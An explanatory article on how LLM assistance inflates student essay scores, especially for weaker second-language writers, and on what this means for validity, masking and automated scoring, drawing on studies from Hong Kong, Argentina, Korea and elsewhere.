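# AI assistance, student writing scores and the learner's own proficiency

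## What is a score on a student's essay supposed to tell us?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that produces text in reply to a written request. Students who write with one often hand in essays that earn higher marks than they could earn alone, and researchers often report the largest gains among weaker writers. Much of the research concerns people writing in a second language (L2), especially learners of English as a foreign language (EFL). It bears on an old problem in educational measurement, which is what a teacher, university or employer can conclude about a student from the mark on an essay they handed in.

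A sixteen-year-old in Hong Kong who usually earns about 4 marks out of 15 for her English compositions might hand in a homework assignment that earns 12. The assignment, a magazine article introducing tai chi to tourists, has accurate complex sentences, paragraphs in a sensible order and almost no grammar mistakes, so 12 is the right mark for it under the marking scheme. But the school also uses marks to sort pupils into classes and to decide who needs more work on tenses, and for those purposes the mark has to reflect what she can do on her own. She may have improved, an aunt who teaches English may have helped her, or an LLM may have written most of the article.

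The girl is invented, but her task comes from a real study. In *Exploring How EFL Students Talk To and Through AI to Develop Texts*, Woo, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 44 students in five Hong Kong secondary schools as they wrote articles with chatbots on topics including tai chi. One student asked a chatbot to "list 5 benefits of tai chi". Another had it generate a writing plan, then an introduction of about 80 words, then the third part "in about 150 words". The people who marked the articles did not know how much of each one came from a chatbot.

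### How markers arrive at a number

The simplest method is holistic marking, in which the marker reads the essay and gives one number for its overall quality. This is quick, but readers can't tell from the number why the essay received it. An analytic rubric is a marking scheme that gives separate points for named qualities and describes what the work looks like at each level.

The rubric for Hong Kong's school-leaving examination, the Hong Kong Diploma of Secondary Education (HKDSE), has three headings: content, language and organisation. The territory's test for Secondary 3 pupils has the same three, as the Hong Kong Examinations and Assessment Authority (HKEAA) shows in *Territory-wide System Assessment 2022 Secondary 3 English Language Writing* (2022). Woo and his co-workers reproduce a version of the HKDSE rubric that scores each heading from 0 to 7. *The Crutch or the Ceiling* (Susanto,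 Woo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 90 Hong Kong students who wrote with older or newer LLMs, prints a shorter version with 5 points per heading and 15 in all. This version describes three levels, roughly as follows.

| Points | Content | Language | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Does what the task asks; nearly all relevant; most ideas developed | Wide range of accurate sentences; occasional errors that never obscure the meaning; some sophisticated vocabulary | Ideas develop logically; strong links between parts |
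| 3 | Only just does what the task asks; gaps or padding; thin ideas | Simple sentences mostly right; repetitive structures; errors sometimes obscure the meaning | Some parts have a clear topic; linking is patchy |
| 1 | Barely attempts the task; relevant now and then | A few correct short sentences; errors often obscure the meaning | Some attempt to group topics; a few linking words |

An article with 4 points under each heading therefore gets 12. Susanto and colleagues counted totals of 10 and above as high and totals below 5 as low, so the girl with the tai chi article has moved from the low band to the high one. One of the researchers and an experienced English teacher first compared how they interpreted the criteria on sample scripts, then marked every text separately. When their marks differed, they used the average.

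The third method is automated scoring. Older programs compare a new essay with human-marked essays on the same question. An LLM can instead use the rubric as its instructions. For example, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used an LLM to mark each essay on the same dimensions as the human graders, and averaged the human and machine marks for its main results. Automated scores need supporting evidence, as all scores do, and *Evaluating the role of AI in writing assessment development* (2026) addresses this need. All three methods start from the text.

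### Four terms from measurement

The construct is the ability that the examiners want to measure. For the HKDSE writing paper, HKEAA's *Seminars on HKDSE Core Subjects* (2024) includes in this ability writing for different audiences and purposes with enough supporting ideas, using varied vocabulary and grammar accurately, planning a coherent text, and drafting and revising it. Candidates get two hours to write one piece of about 200 words and another of about 400. Although the construct includes drafting and revising, markers see only the finished text.

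Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning people give to a score and the use they make of it. A spelling test can be good evidence of how well a child spells but poor evidence of whether the child can argue a case. So we can't say whether an essay is a valid assessment until we know what someone wants to conclude from the score.

Reliability is the share of the differences between scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Suppose the total scores in a class have a variance of 9 (variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD, the usual measure of spread), and that disagreement between markers, good and bad days, and luck with the topic account for 2 of those 9. Reliability is then 7/9, or about 0.78. Most uses of a score require high reliability, but high reliability does not make the score valid. Even if four markers all gave the tai chi article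 12, we still would not know whose English the score describes.

Construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from something other than the ability being tested. Educators Technology's *inclusive assessment* (2026) describes a course that teaches students to analyse a historical source and then tests them with a closed-book, handwritten, ninety-minute exam. Some of the spread in marks will come from handwriting speed, composure in a silent room and fluency in English. Fluency in English is irrelevant to the ability the history exam is meant to test, but it is most of what examiners look for in the HKDSE writing paper. Assessors can call a source of variance irrelevant only after they have defined the construct, and the same applies to skill in using an LLM.

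### From the text to the writer

The mark on a student's composition about tai chi matters because it normally lets us infer how well she can write on similar tasks. Measurement theorists break this inference into steps. First, the mark has to be a fair summary of the text's quality. Next, it has to generalise, which means the student would earn about the same on another topic of this kind, from another marker, on another day. Last, it has to extrapolate beyond the test, say to the reports she will write at university. *When Students Use AI* uses a longer chain of six inferences and finds ten places where a student's reliance on AI can weaken the argument.

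The tai chi article passes the first step, because it does deserve a 12. The second step, generalisation, depends on an assumption the rubric doesn't state, that the writer produced the text. If an LLM supplied the sentences, the 12 may still predict what the girl will hand in next month with the same LLM, but not what she will write without it in the examination hall. Whether two tasks are "similar" depends partly on what help the writer has, and the score alone doesn't record this. The school wanted to measure her unaided proficiency, meaning how well she writes this sort of text with no AI help, but it may have an assisted score, the mark for a text she produced with an LLM.

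In an examination hall, invigilators protect the assumption that the candidate wrote the essay. When HKEAA (2024) explained at a seminar that markers "mark positively based on what the candidate has written", the phrase could therefore be taken literally. The official marking scheme gives 0 for content that is totally irrelevant or memorised, and for an answer whose ideas all come from the question paper. But markers can penalise borrowed text only if they recognise it, and text that an LLM has just composed for the question has no original to recognise.

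Homework was not a pure sample of unaided ability even before 2022, since students had spellcheckers, grammar checkers, model essays, machine translation and help from relatives. *Writing in the AI era*, a position paper on second-language writing, reviews this history and accepts that writing with tools and other people's help is normal, but it distinguishes LLMs from earlier aids. Dictionaries and model texts help writers make choices but do not usually make the choices for them, whereas an LLM can return finished, well-shaped prose that a student may adopt nearly unchanged. The paper describes the help now available as "powerful and invisible", and counts the damage to the assumption that grades recognise individual effort among the most serious risks. That seems right. The assumption was always approximate, but teachers could accept this while the help was weak or left traces.

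### What an LLM can take over

How much a score still tells depends on which part of the work the student handed over. In rough order of how much of the writing they replace, the kinds of help are these:

- **Correcting errors.** The student writes the text and the LLM repairs spelling, grammar and punctuation. The language mark no longer shows how many mistakes she makes. Content and organisation are still hers.
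- **Rewording.** The LLM rephrases her sentences. Range of vocabulary, sentence structure and tone now come largely from the system, so little of the language mark describes her.
- **Suggesting ideas or structure.** The LLM proposes points to make, or an outline, and she writes the sentences.
- **Drafting passages.** The LLM writes an introduction or a section, which she pastes in or edits.
- **Writing the whole.** She gives the LLM the task and hands in the result.

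The list is ordered by how much text is replaced, which does not match the rubric neatly. A student who takes her ideas and outline from a chatbot but writes all the text herself puts her scores in doubt under two of the three headings, which are worth 10 of the 15 points, while a student who has a chatbot reword her own draft mainly puts the 5 points for language in doubt. Susanto and colleagues use a coarser division into polishing, help with ideas and argument, and production of continuous text. Outsourcing means having the LLM do the task rather than using it for explanation, feedback or correction, and the last two kinds of assistance on the list are outsourcing.

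In real sessions, students mix different kinds of help. Woo and colleagues logged 384 prompts, including 81 detailed writing instructions, 76 questions, 71 search-style requests for facts and 62 requests to rewrite something. They judged that the AI carried most of the responsibility for the writing in 23 of the 44 cases and the student did in 11. Six students shared it with the AI, and four fitted no pattern. Of the 23 students who relied most on the AI, 14 pasted in a chatbot's entire answer at least once. Average scores for content, language and organisation did not differ significantly between the groups. The comparison covered only 24 texts, in groups of 11, 9 and 4, so it could have missed anything but a large difference. Because every student in it had used a chatbot, it also cannot show what they would have scored without one.

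Surveys give an idea of how common each kind is. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom in December 2025. Of these students, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The most common use was to have concepts explained (61%), while 40% had used it to suggest ideas and 39% to structure their thoughts. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work. Twelve per cent had put AI text in directly, up from 8% a year earlier and 3% the year before that. The students reported what they had ever done, so these are shares of students, not of essays, and people may under-report uses they think look bad.

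The British figure does not hold everywhere. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of students at that one American college had never used a generative AI tool during the school year, and only 13% used one often or very often. Use also varies with family background. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of students from professional and other white-collar households had used AI to generate text for any purpose, against 51% of those from manual-worker or unemployed households. If such differences affect marks, they are an ordinary source of construct-irrelevant variance.

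### Inflation, masking and cheating

Three different things can go wrong with the girl's 12, and discussions of AI in schools often run them together.

Inflation is the amount by which an assisted score exceeds what the same learner would earn unaided on a comparable task. If she would have earned 4 alone, the inflation is 8 points. Her teacher cannot work this out from the article because it does not show her unaided score. The teacher can estimate that score roughly from memory of her earlier compositions, but the estimate gets worse as more of those compositions are assisted.

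Masking is a loss of information about who can do what, and it is easiest to see when several students are compared. Three classmates might earn 4, 8 and 12 on their own. If help adds 2 points to each score, all three are inflated, but the teacher can still tell the students apart and knows who needs the extra lesson. If help brings all three to about 12, she can no longer tell who needs it. Susanto and colleagues use the word mainly for individual cases, where the LLM's text hides a weaker writer's level, and they conclude that this masking works only up to a point.

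Cheating is breaking a rule about what help is allowed. It can happen with almost no inflation, as when a student uses AI to check two commas despite a ban. Inflation and masking can also happen without cheating. The students in Susanto and colleagues' study were trained to prompt the models and had up to two weeks to revise with them. The students Woo and colleagues recorded were told to include some of a chatbot's words. None of them broke a rule, yet marks on their work have the same gap between score and proficiency as marks on a secretly assisted essay. The rules also vary from place to place. In the British poll, 37% of students agreed that their institution encourages them to use AI and 36% disagreed. Using a chatbot's paragraph can be misconduct in one course and part of the assigned work in another, but the paragraph raises the score by the same amount in both.

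## How much do scores rise, and for which writers?

Weak writers could gain the most from an LLM because their own text is furthest below what the LLM can write. They could also gain the least, if it takes a good writer to ask for the right thing and notice when the answer is poor. Susanto and colleagues studied this in Hong Kong by comparing students who wrote with LLMs from before ChatGPT with students who used the chatbots that followed it.

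### Older and newer models in Hong Kong

Between April and December 2022, 44 secondary students wrote short stories with a text generator built on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, early LLMs that usually returned one to several sentences. Between December 2022 and June 2023, another 46 students wrote feature articles through Poe, an app that offers many chatbots, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, which could write an entire article. Both groups started in a two-hour workshop at school. The students coloured any passage that an LLM had written or substantially revised, so the researchers could estimate how much of each text came from AI.

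In both groups, 20% to 22% of students were in the top band, with 10 marks or more out of 15, and the average within that band was slightly higher for students with the older LLMs. Lower down, the students with chatbots did markedly better. Fewer of them scored below 5, more were in the middle band, and the averages within the low and middle bands were higher. Susanto and colleagues also ranked each group from best to worst and compared students at the same rank. Near the top the marks were similar, but towards the bottom the average with chatbots was often nearly double the average with older LLMs. (The paper describes the rank groups as tens in one place and fives in another, so this gap opens after either the 15th student or the 30th.)

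The low scorers' advantage was largest in content, then organisation, and smallest in language, even though the tools are known for fixing grammar. This fits how the tools had changed. GPT-2 could add a sentence to a story, which the student then had to make fit, whereas a chatbot could supply five points about tai chi and put them in order.

However, compositions that contained more AI text tended to get lower marks under all three headings. Susanto and colleagues think that weaker writers probably can't match strong ones even with a chatbot, because they don't know enough about writing to judge and improve its output.

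### Problems with the comparison

None of the students wrote anything without help, so nobody knows what any of them would have earned alone. A "low performer" in this study is a student who got a low mark with an LLM. If the girl with the tai chi article had taken part, she would have counted as a high performer, and her gain would not have shown up among the low performers. The top band may have included several students like her. The paper's finding that top performers gained nothing from newer models therefore applies to students with top marks, who were not necessarily strong writers. The literature review mentions school banding, a rough measure of the level of a school's pupils, as the study's proficiency variable. Banding would have been a better way to group the students, but the results group them by mark.

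The ranked comparison has the same weakness. The group with chatbots had fewer very low marks, most likely because the chatbots helped weak writers. But the two groups also did different tasks. The chatbot group wrote feature articles, which have a conventional structure and facts that students can look up. The first group wrote stories, which need a plot, so some of its low marks may reflect the difficulty of writing a story with a tool that produced a few sentences at a time. The groups also contained different students, who were not randomly assigned. When the researchers ranked students by share of AI text instead of by mark, the advantage of the newer models was less consistent, and some sets of five students did better with the old LLMs.

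The study also has two important inconsistencies. Its list of chatbots includes Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024, although data collection reportedly ended in June 2023. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, which matters because the study compares model generations. And according to the abstract, the newer models increased vocabulary variety among lower-proficiency learners, but in the results the increase is greatest among high scorers and small in the bottom third.

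The researchers therefore infer masking. To observe it, they would have needed marks for the same students with and without assistance, with the unaided marks spread out and the assisted marks close together. Their closest evidence comes from readability formulas, which count things like word length and sentence length. In the group with chatbots, these formulas gave almost the same results for the high, middle and low bands. Human markers still gave the same texts very different marks, so any masking had not eliminated the differences between scripts.

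### Why more AI text can go with lower marks

The negative correlation looks like evidence that AI text drags marks down. It could arise even if AI helped every student.

Suppose one writer scores 4 alone and 7 with a chatbot that wrote 80% of her text, while another scores 11 alone and 11.5 with a chatbot that wrote 20% of his. Both gained, and the heavier user gained six times as much. But a researcher who has only the finished articles would see that the one with more AI text scored lower, and would report that marks fall as AI text increases.

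The arithmetic has two parts. Going from the stronger writer to the weaker one, the AI share rises by 60 percentage points and the unaided mark falls by 7, which is about 1.17 marks for every 10 points of AI share. Over the same distance the gain from AI rises by 2.5, or about 0.42 marks per 10 points. The assisted mark falls by the difference, 0.75. In general, because an assisted score is the unaided score plus the gain,

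cov(AI share, assisted score) = cov(AI share, unaided score) + cov(AI share, gain),

where the covariance (cov) is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The left side is negative whenever weak writers' heavier use of AI outweighs the extra marks they get from it.

Statisticians call this a selection effect, in which students chose how much AI to use and the weaker ones chose more. Susanto and colleagues give some support for this explanation, saying that students with lower marks tend to rely more on LLMs. The other explanation may also be partly true, since a student who pastes in three paragraphs that don't fit together could lose marks for organisation. We can't tell from the correlation how much each contributes, because it includes no unaided scores.

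If students choose how much they use AI, the correlation should also vary between settings, and it does. *Beyond Self-Regulated Learning Processes* (2025) grouped students by how they approached a writing task. Students who integrated generative AI into their work scored significantly higher than those who used traditional writing strategies or focused on rereading the source material. This is the opposite of the Hong Kong pattern. The result isn't very stable, though, since the AI-integrated writers averaged 16.7 and the traditional writers 16.5 under a benchmark grouping method.

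### The same task with and without help

A better design has people write both with and without an LLM, or assigns them at random to one or the other. In *Exploring AI-assistance in L2 Chinese writing with standardized assessment tasks* (Song and Tang, 2025), 26 university learners of Mandarin answered questions from the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exam, which American secondary students take for university credit. On each of two days, the learners could use ChatGPT for only one of the questions. Two professional raters marked the answers independently, and scores were consistently higher with ChatGPT. The learners mostly asked it for vocabulary and translations, so even fairly modest help raised their marks.

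Baines, Patrao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Student Performance in Academic Writing*, studied 21 undergraduates in Britain, about half of whom had a first language other than English. Each student wrote two 25-minute essays about the brain, one with ChatGPT and one without, in varying order. Markers who did not know which essays had been written with ChatGPT gave those essays higher grades.

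Using AI only for editing also changes the finished text. *A cynical pilot study on AI-assisted university student writing development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) followed 93 first-year students in Japan for a semester. A control group edited their own English, and the others edited with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group's final drafts were relatively free of errors, but their unedited drafts were no better in overall quality than the control group's. A teacher who collected only the final drafts would have overestimated how accurately the ChatGPT group wrote without help.

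AI feedback can also raise scores. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a 2024 experiment by Jennifer Meyer in which 200 German secondary students received AI feedback on a draft essay in English. Their revised essays were stronger than those of 250 students who revised without any feedback. The experiment did not compare AI feedback with a teacher's comments, which might have helped as much.

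Some kinds of help barely change the score. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students revised argumentative essays with chatbots designed to connect their reasoning to their revisions. On each rubric quality, about 60% to 80% of students scored the same after revising as before. Scores that changed usually went up.

The clearest null result comes from a pilot at the University of Minnesota. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, randomly assigned 24 students to write a short opinion essay with no LLM, with at most three prompts and short replies, or with unlimited access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average grades were 88.66%, 88.39% and 89.38%. All the students had native-level English and 71% rated themselves strong writers, so there was little room to improve. With only eight students per group, a comparison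 of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.5 SD, which is very large. The grades also don't match the paper's average scores for seven headings, each out of 5, which imply totals of about 89%, 91% and 92% if the headings were weighted equally. On grammar, the unaided group averaged 3.9, against 4.9 with limited access and 4.7 with unlimited access. A small benefit, mostly in accuracy, would fit these numbers about as well as no benefit.

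### Splitting the results by proficiency

In these studies, writing done with AI assistance usually scores higher. To find out who gains most, researchers need to know each writer's level beforehand, preferably from a separate test.

A separate test is needed because of regression to the mean. Suppose an essay score has a reliability of 7/9, as in the earlier example. Students who score 3 points below average on one unaided essay had, on average, some bad luck that day, so we'd expect them to score only about 2.3 points below average on the next. They gain about 0.7 points relative to the class without any help. A researcher who uses the unaided essay to identify weak writers, and then subtracts that same score from the assisted one, will count the 0.7 as a benefit of AI. Strong writers' scores tend to fall relative to the class, because their first scores included some good luck.

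Liang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI-assisted writing's differential impact on EFL learners and implications for adaptive instruction*, divided 17 Chinese university students into low, intermediate and high proficiency groups and analysed 85 pieces of their writing. The low group improved significantly, and the other two hardly improved. The low and intermediate groups used AI mainly to make up for gaps in their English, while the high group spent more effort refining prompts. People expect this pattern, but with five or six students per group, the study may have been too small to detect improvement in the other two groups. The researchers describe the gains as coming "after AI-assisted training", which could refer to texts written with AI or to what students could do on their own afterwards. In the second case, the result would concern learning rather than scores inflated by AI help.

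*Sustainable L2 writing pedagogy in Turkish higher education* (Selvi, Irgatoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedback from ChatGPT benefited intermediate students more than advanced ones. A separate English test placed 40 students in the intermediate group and 44 in the advanced group. The students wrote argumentative essays of 150 to 180 words in class, in 30 minutes, with no digital tools. Over ten weeks, one class received feedback from ChatGPT, another from the grammar checker Grammarly and a third from the instructor. The ChatGPT class improved most. Each type of feedback went to only one class, so other differences between the classes could have affected the comparison. The study included no beginners. Because the students wrote without AI, their scores are weak evidence of how much AI help during writing would have raised them.

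### Larger experiments

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy. The students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's shop, and some class sessions had access to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-4o. Trained human graders scored the students with access almost one point higher on a five-point scale. These students' answers were also more similar to those of experts. OpenAI collaborated on the research and has an interest in the result, but the large sample and random assignment make a real effect hard to doubt. The company's account does not break down the results by students' ability.

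Other trials also found improvements. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews several, including one with 150 Chinese university students in which those using ChatGPT outscored both a control group and a group using older feedback software. In another, with 259 students, AI feedback had stronger effects on organisation than on content. A study of graduate students found that their work improved from A− to A, about the largest gain possible from that starting grade. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found that participants given AI access wrote better essays, both with it and a week later without it.

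The largest of these tests to compare people of different backgrounds used a workplace email rather than an essay. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a message from a fictional boss with a report attached. Participants had to write a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Content counted for two thirds of the score and writing for one third. The researchers had decided in advance to compare people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course with people who had not.

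Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated group. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.242 SD in the less educated group and 0.834 SD in the more educated group, which shrank the gap by about three quarters, to 0.139 SD. Education doesn't depend on the score, so neither regression to the mean nor sorting by outcome can explain the narrowing. The effect of using AI may be larger than the effect of having access, since 16% of those with access didn't use it and about 13% of the control group seem to have used AI anyway. An LLM did the grading, but two students who marked a sample by hand without knowing who had AI gave similar scores.

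This comes much closer to observing masking than the Hong Kong study does. A reader who saw only the assisted emails would learn much less about which group a writer belonged to. The participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among those who had used it for the email, the education groups differed by 0.200 SD. That test had different questions and scoring, so 0.139 and 0.200 are not on the same scale, but the groups clearly still differed.

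It is less clear how far the result applies to essays, because education is a crude stand-in for writing ability and the participants were adults working in their own language. Cruces and colleagues also list experiments from other kinds of work. In most of them, including a 2023 study by Noy and Zhang of 444 professionals, AI helped weaker workers more, but in others it helped stronger ones more. When Kenyan entrepreneurs received AI business advice, the high performers gained and the low performers lost, and in a university debating competition the more able debaters benefited most. Entrepreneurs have to act on the advice and debaters have to argue in person, whereas a weak student can simply hand in the AI's work as a homework essay.

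Even for essays, AI help doesn't always close gaps. *Content vs. Form* (2026) used an LLM to rewrite student essays at six levels of quality, modelled on scores for the SAT, an American university admissions test. As the target level rose, predicted marks rose in parallel for students from richer and poorer families, and the gap between them stayed about the same. The researchers had every student's essay rewritten in the same way, whereas real students choose how much help to take. Still, the study shows that an LLM can inflate essay marks without hiding much of the gap between the two groups.

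Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, don't settle which writers gain most. In *Can generative AI really improve language learning?* (2026), Saarela and her co-workers combined 175 results from 51 studies and found large positive effects on language proficiency, especially in speaking and writing. They report that effects varied with who the learners were, but don't say in their summary whether weaker learners gained more. Answering that for assisted scores would require separating studies in which learners had AI at the final test from those in which they didn't.

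The gains in small studies may also be inflated. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes*, a meta-analysis of learning in general rather than essays, found an average effect of 1.216 SD in small samples and about half an SD in medium and large ones. This pattern is common in research, partly because small studies with dull results are less likely to be published. It's a reason to put more weight on the Argentine and Bocconi experiments than on studies of 17 or 26 people. The meta-analysis also found larger effects on researchers' own tests (0.984) than on standardised tests (0.557).

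### Can a weak writer now reach the top band?

The limit that Susanto and colleagues describe could come from the LLM or from the student. A rough model helps to separate these two explanations. Suppose an article's mark is the average of the marks the student and the LLM would each earn alone, weighted by how much of the text each wrote. Two students would then receive the following marks out of 15.

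| The LLM's own text would earn | Student who earns 4 alone, half AI text | Same student, 80% AI text | Student who earns 11 alone, half AI text | Same student, 80% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| 14 | 9 | 12 | 12.5 | 13.4 |

With an LLM whose own text would score 8, the weaker student can't reach 10 however much of it she uses, and the stronger student does better writing alone. With an LLM whose text would score 12 or 14, the weaker student can reach the top band if she uses enough of it. The gap between the two students depends only on the share of AI text. It is 3.5 marks when the share is half and 1.4 when it is 80%. A better LLM therefore raises both students' scores, but it narrows the gap only if they use more of its text. Real marks aren't simple averages, since an essay made of good parts can still be incoherent, but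 the calculation shows why a limit found with GPT-2 need not hold for later LLMs.

The top band in Hong Kong wasn't very demanding, either. An article could reach it with a total of 10, made up of 3, 3 and 4 under the three headings, and a 3 for content means that the article only just does what the task asks. A current chatbot can write a 400-word article for tourists that would score comfortably above 10, and a student needs little skill to ask for one.

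In the Argentine data, Cruces and colleagues similarly found that participants who relied heavily on GPT-4.1 did well on the email even when they put in little effort themselves. This suggests that weak writers can get a good mark without being able to refine an LLM's text. The remaining gap partly reflected skill, since more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better. But the gap was small, and developers have since released stronger models. The old limit has probably disappeared on short, self-contained tasks. It may persist where the student has to supply information the chatbot doesn't have, such as what happened in a class discussion or the results of her own experiment.

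Students also don't always use all the help available to them. Of the eight students with unlimited LLM access in Christenson and colleagues' pilot, six began the essay themselves and turned to the LLM later. A weak writer who works this way may miss the top band even with the best model, because she wrote much of the text herself.

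## Why do rubrics, teachers and scoring software reward AI-assisted text?

An LLM can raise a mark only by changing features of the text that earn points, and in second-language (L2) essays it changes much more of the text than the errors.

In *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025) compared professional proofreaders' corrections of 656 English essays, written by 328 university students from ten parts of Asia, with three LLMs' corrections of the same original essays. Both kinds of correction made neighbouring words fit together more naturally, but only the LLMs made the vocabulary much more varied. GPT-4o barely lengthened the average essay but added about 20 different words to it, whereas the proofreaders added fewer than one. GPT-4o also added about 14 adjectives per 1,000 words, against 2 for the proofreaders, and used more abstract nouns. The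 LLMs turned a clause about companies that "will ask the job experiences" into "Companies looking to hire often require prior work experience". Sometimes they shifted the meaning, as when "I often can smell" became "I often catch a whiff".

The proofreaders had instructions not to rewrite the essays, and the prompt for the LLMs did not include this instruction, which may explain some of the difference. But a student who asks a chatbot to correct her English probably won't include it either.

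The top language score in the Hong Kong rubric requires range and sophisticated vocabulary as well as accuracy. A proofreader who only removes errors improves accuracy, but an LLM also supplies the other two, so it can move a script up the whole scale. It also makes scripts harder to tell apart. After LLM proofreading, the differences between lower and higher proficiency levels became hard to see on Sung and colleagues' measure of how well neighbouring words fit together.

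LLMs also change how writers address their readers. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, had four LLMs polish 106 argumentative essays by upper-intermediate students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The students used words like "we", "you" and "our" about 17 times per 1,000 words, and the polished versions used them 2 to 5 times. Rhetorical questions became rarer too. Liu and Zhu see both as forms of politeness that involve the reader in the argument. Polishing sometimes also made the writer sound more certain, as when one student's "I feel it is not advisable" became "I do not generally advise". This varied by model. Gemini 1.5 halved the number of hedges such as "perhaps", while DeepSeek V3.2 slightly increased it.

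The prompt asked for the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", so we can't tell what a plain request to fix the grammar would have done. Liu and Zhu also argue that the LLMs erased differences between students, because the standard deviation of these features fell. But it has to fall when nearly everyone stops writing "we". Relative to the average, the spread in words addressing the reader grew with three of the four models.

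Whether the impersonal style earns marks depends on the task. Graders would probably prefer it in a formal essay, but taking out "you" would be a mistake in an article inviting tourists to try tai chi.

### A Korean rubric, criterion by criterion

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined how such features earn points. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked six essays by schoolchildren and 24 by LLMs prompted to write at elementary, middle or high school level. The rubric had 16 criteria and a maximum score of 100. The LLM essays averaged 71.79 and the student essays 53.44.

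| Criterion (maximum) | Student essays | LLM essays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction (10) | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Enough evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Depth of evidence (5) | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Counterarguments (5) | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
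| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Seven other criteria (40) | 24.28 | 28.80 | +4.54 |

Spelling and register (whether the tone suits the genre) account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. All three readers gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling, and nearly all the LLM essays got full marks for register.

The scales magnify small differences. An essay earns 10 points for spelling if errors make up less than 1% of its words, 5 points if they make up between 1% and 3%, and nothing above that. In a 500-word essay, the fifth error lowers the score by 5 points, and the fifteenth lowers it by another 5. Register earns either 5 points or none. If an LLM brought the average student essay up to full marks on these two criteria without changing the argument, the total would rise from about 53 to about 62.

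But polish explains only part of the gap. If spelling and register weren't scored, the LLM essays would still lead by about 10 points out of 85. They contained more evidence, better development of it and better responses to counterarguments, which a teacher of argumentative writing would want to reward.

These numbers come from a sample with only two student essays at each school level. The readers used the same rubric for all ages, and the gap was 24.75 points at elementary level but only 8.63 at high school level, so including young children pulled the student average down. The readers also guessed whether a student or an LLM had written each essay while they marked it, and their guesses may have influenced the marks. Most importantly, the study compares essays by LLMs with essays that students wrote without an LLM's help, so the 18.35-point gap doesn't measure how much such help inflates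 a student's score.

The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed least on these criteria. The reliability of their averaged marks was 0.82 for the total, about 0.4 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader thought every LLM wrote more natural Korean than the students did, and another thought the opposite.

### Why long words raise automated scores

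Readability formulas are the simplest case of software turning text into a number. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the best known, estimates the American school grade someone needs to have reached to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "Tai chi is good for old people because it is slow" has 11 words and 13 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 4.29 + 13.95 − 15.59, or about 2.6. A polished version, "Tai chi benefits elderly individuals because its movements are exceptionally gentle," also has 11 words but has 26 syllables, and the 13 extra syllables alone raise the grade to 4.29 + 27.89 − 15.59, or about 16.6. By this formula, the first sentence would suit a seven-year-old and the second a university graduate, although they make nearly the same point.

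Researchers designed these formulas to predict how hard a text is to read. Long words tend to be rarer than short ones, and long sentences tend to be more complicated, so counting both works fairly well on ordinary prose. To someone writing a safety leaflet, a high grade means the text may be too hard for its readers. It raises a student's score only if a teacher or a program treats difficulty as a sign of good writing. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so it would give the tai chi sentence the same grade with its words in random order.

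Some essay-scoring programs also give higher scores for longer words, though they measure other features too. The testing organisation ETS uses the program e-rater, alongside human raters, to score essays for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for postgraduate study. E-rater counts errors in grammar, usage, punctuation and style, and measures average word length and the number and length of the essay's sections. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, generated 2,000 essays with ten LLMs from 2023 and 2024. They compared e-rater's scores with those of expert GRE raters, who did not know that any of the essays came from LLMs.

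On average, e-rater scored all ten models' essays higher than the human raters did. GPT-4o's essays got 5.32 out of 6 from e-rater and 4.67 from the raters, and Gemini 1.5's got 5.08 and 4.78. The gap was widest for the original Llama, which had difficulty producing good essays of the right length. Its essays got 4.04 from e-rater and 1.82 from the raters.

*AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) explains why scoring software rewards AI-assisted text. ETS developed its scoring program, e-rater, using essays written by people. People who write accurate, orderly English often reason well too, so the program could use language as an indirect sign of the quality of the argument. LLMs produce accurate language whether or not the argument is good, so that sign is no longer reliable.

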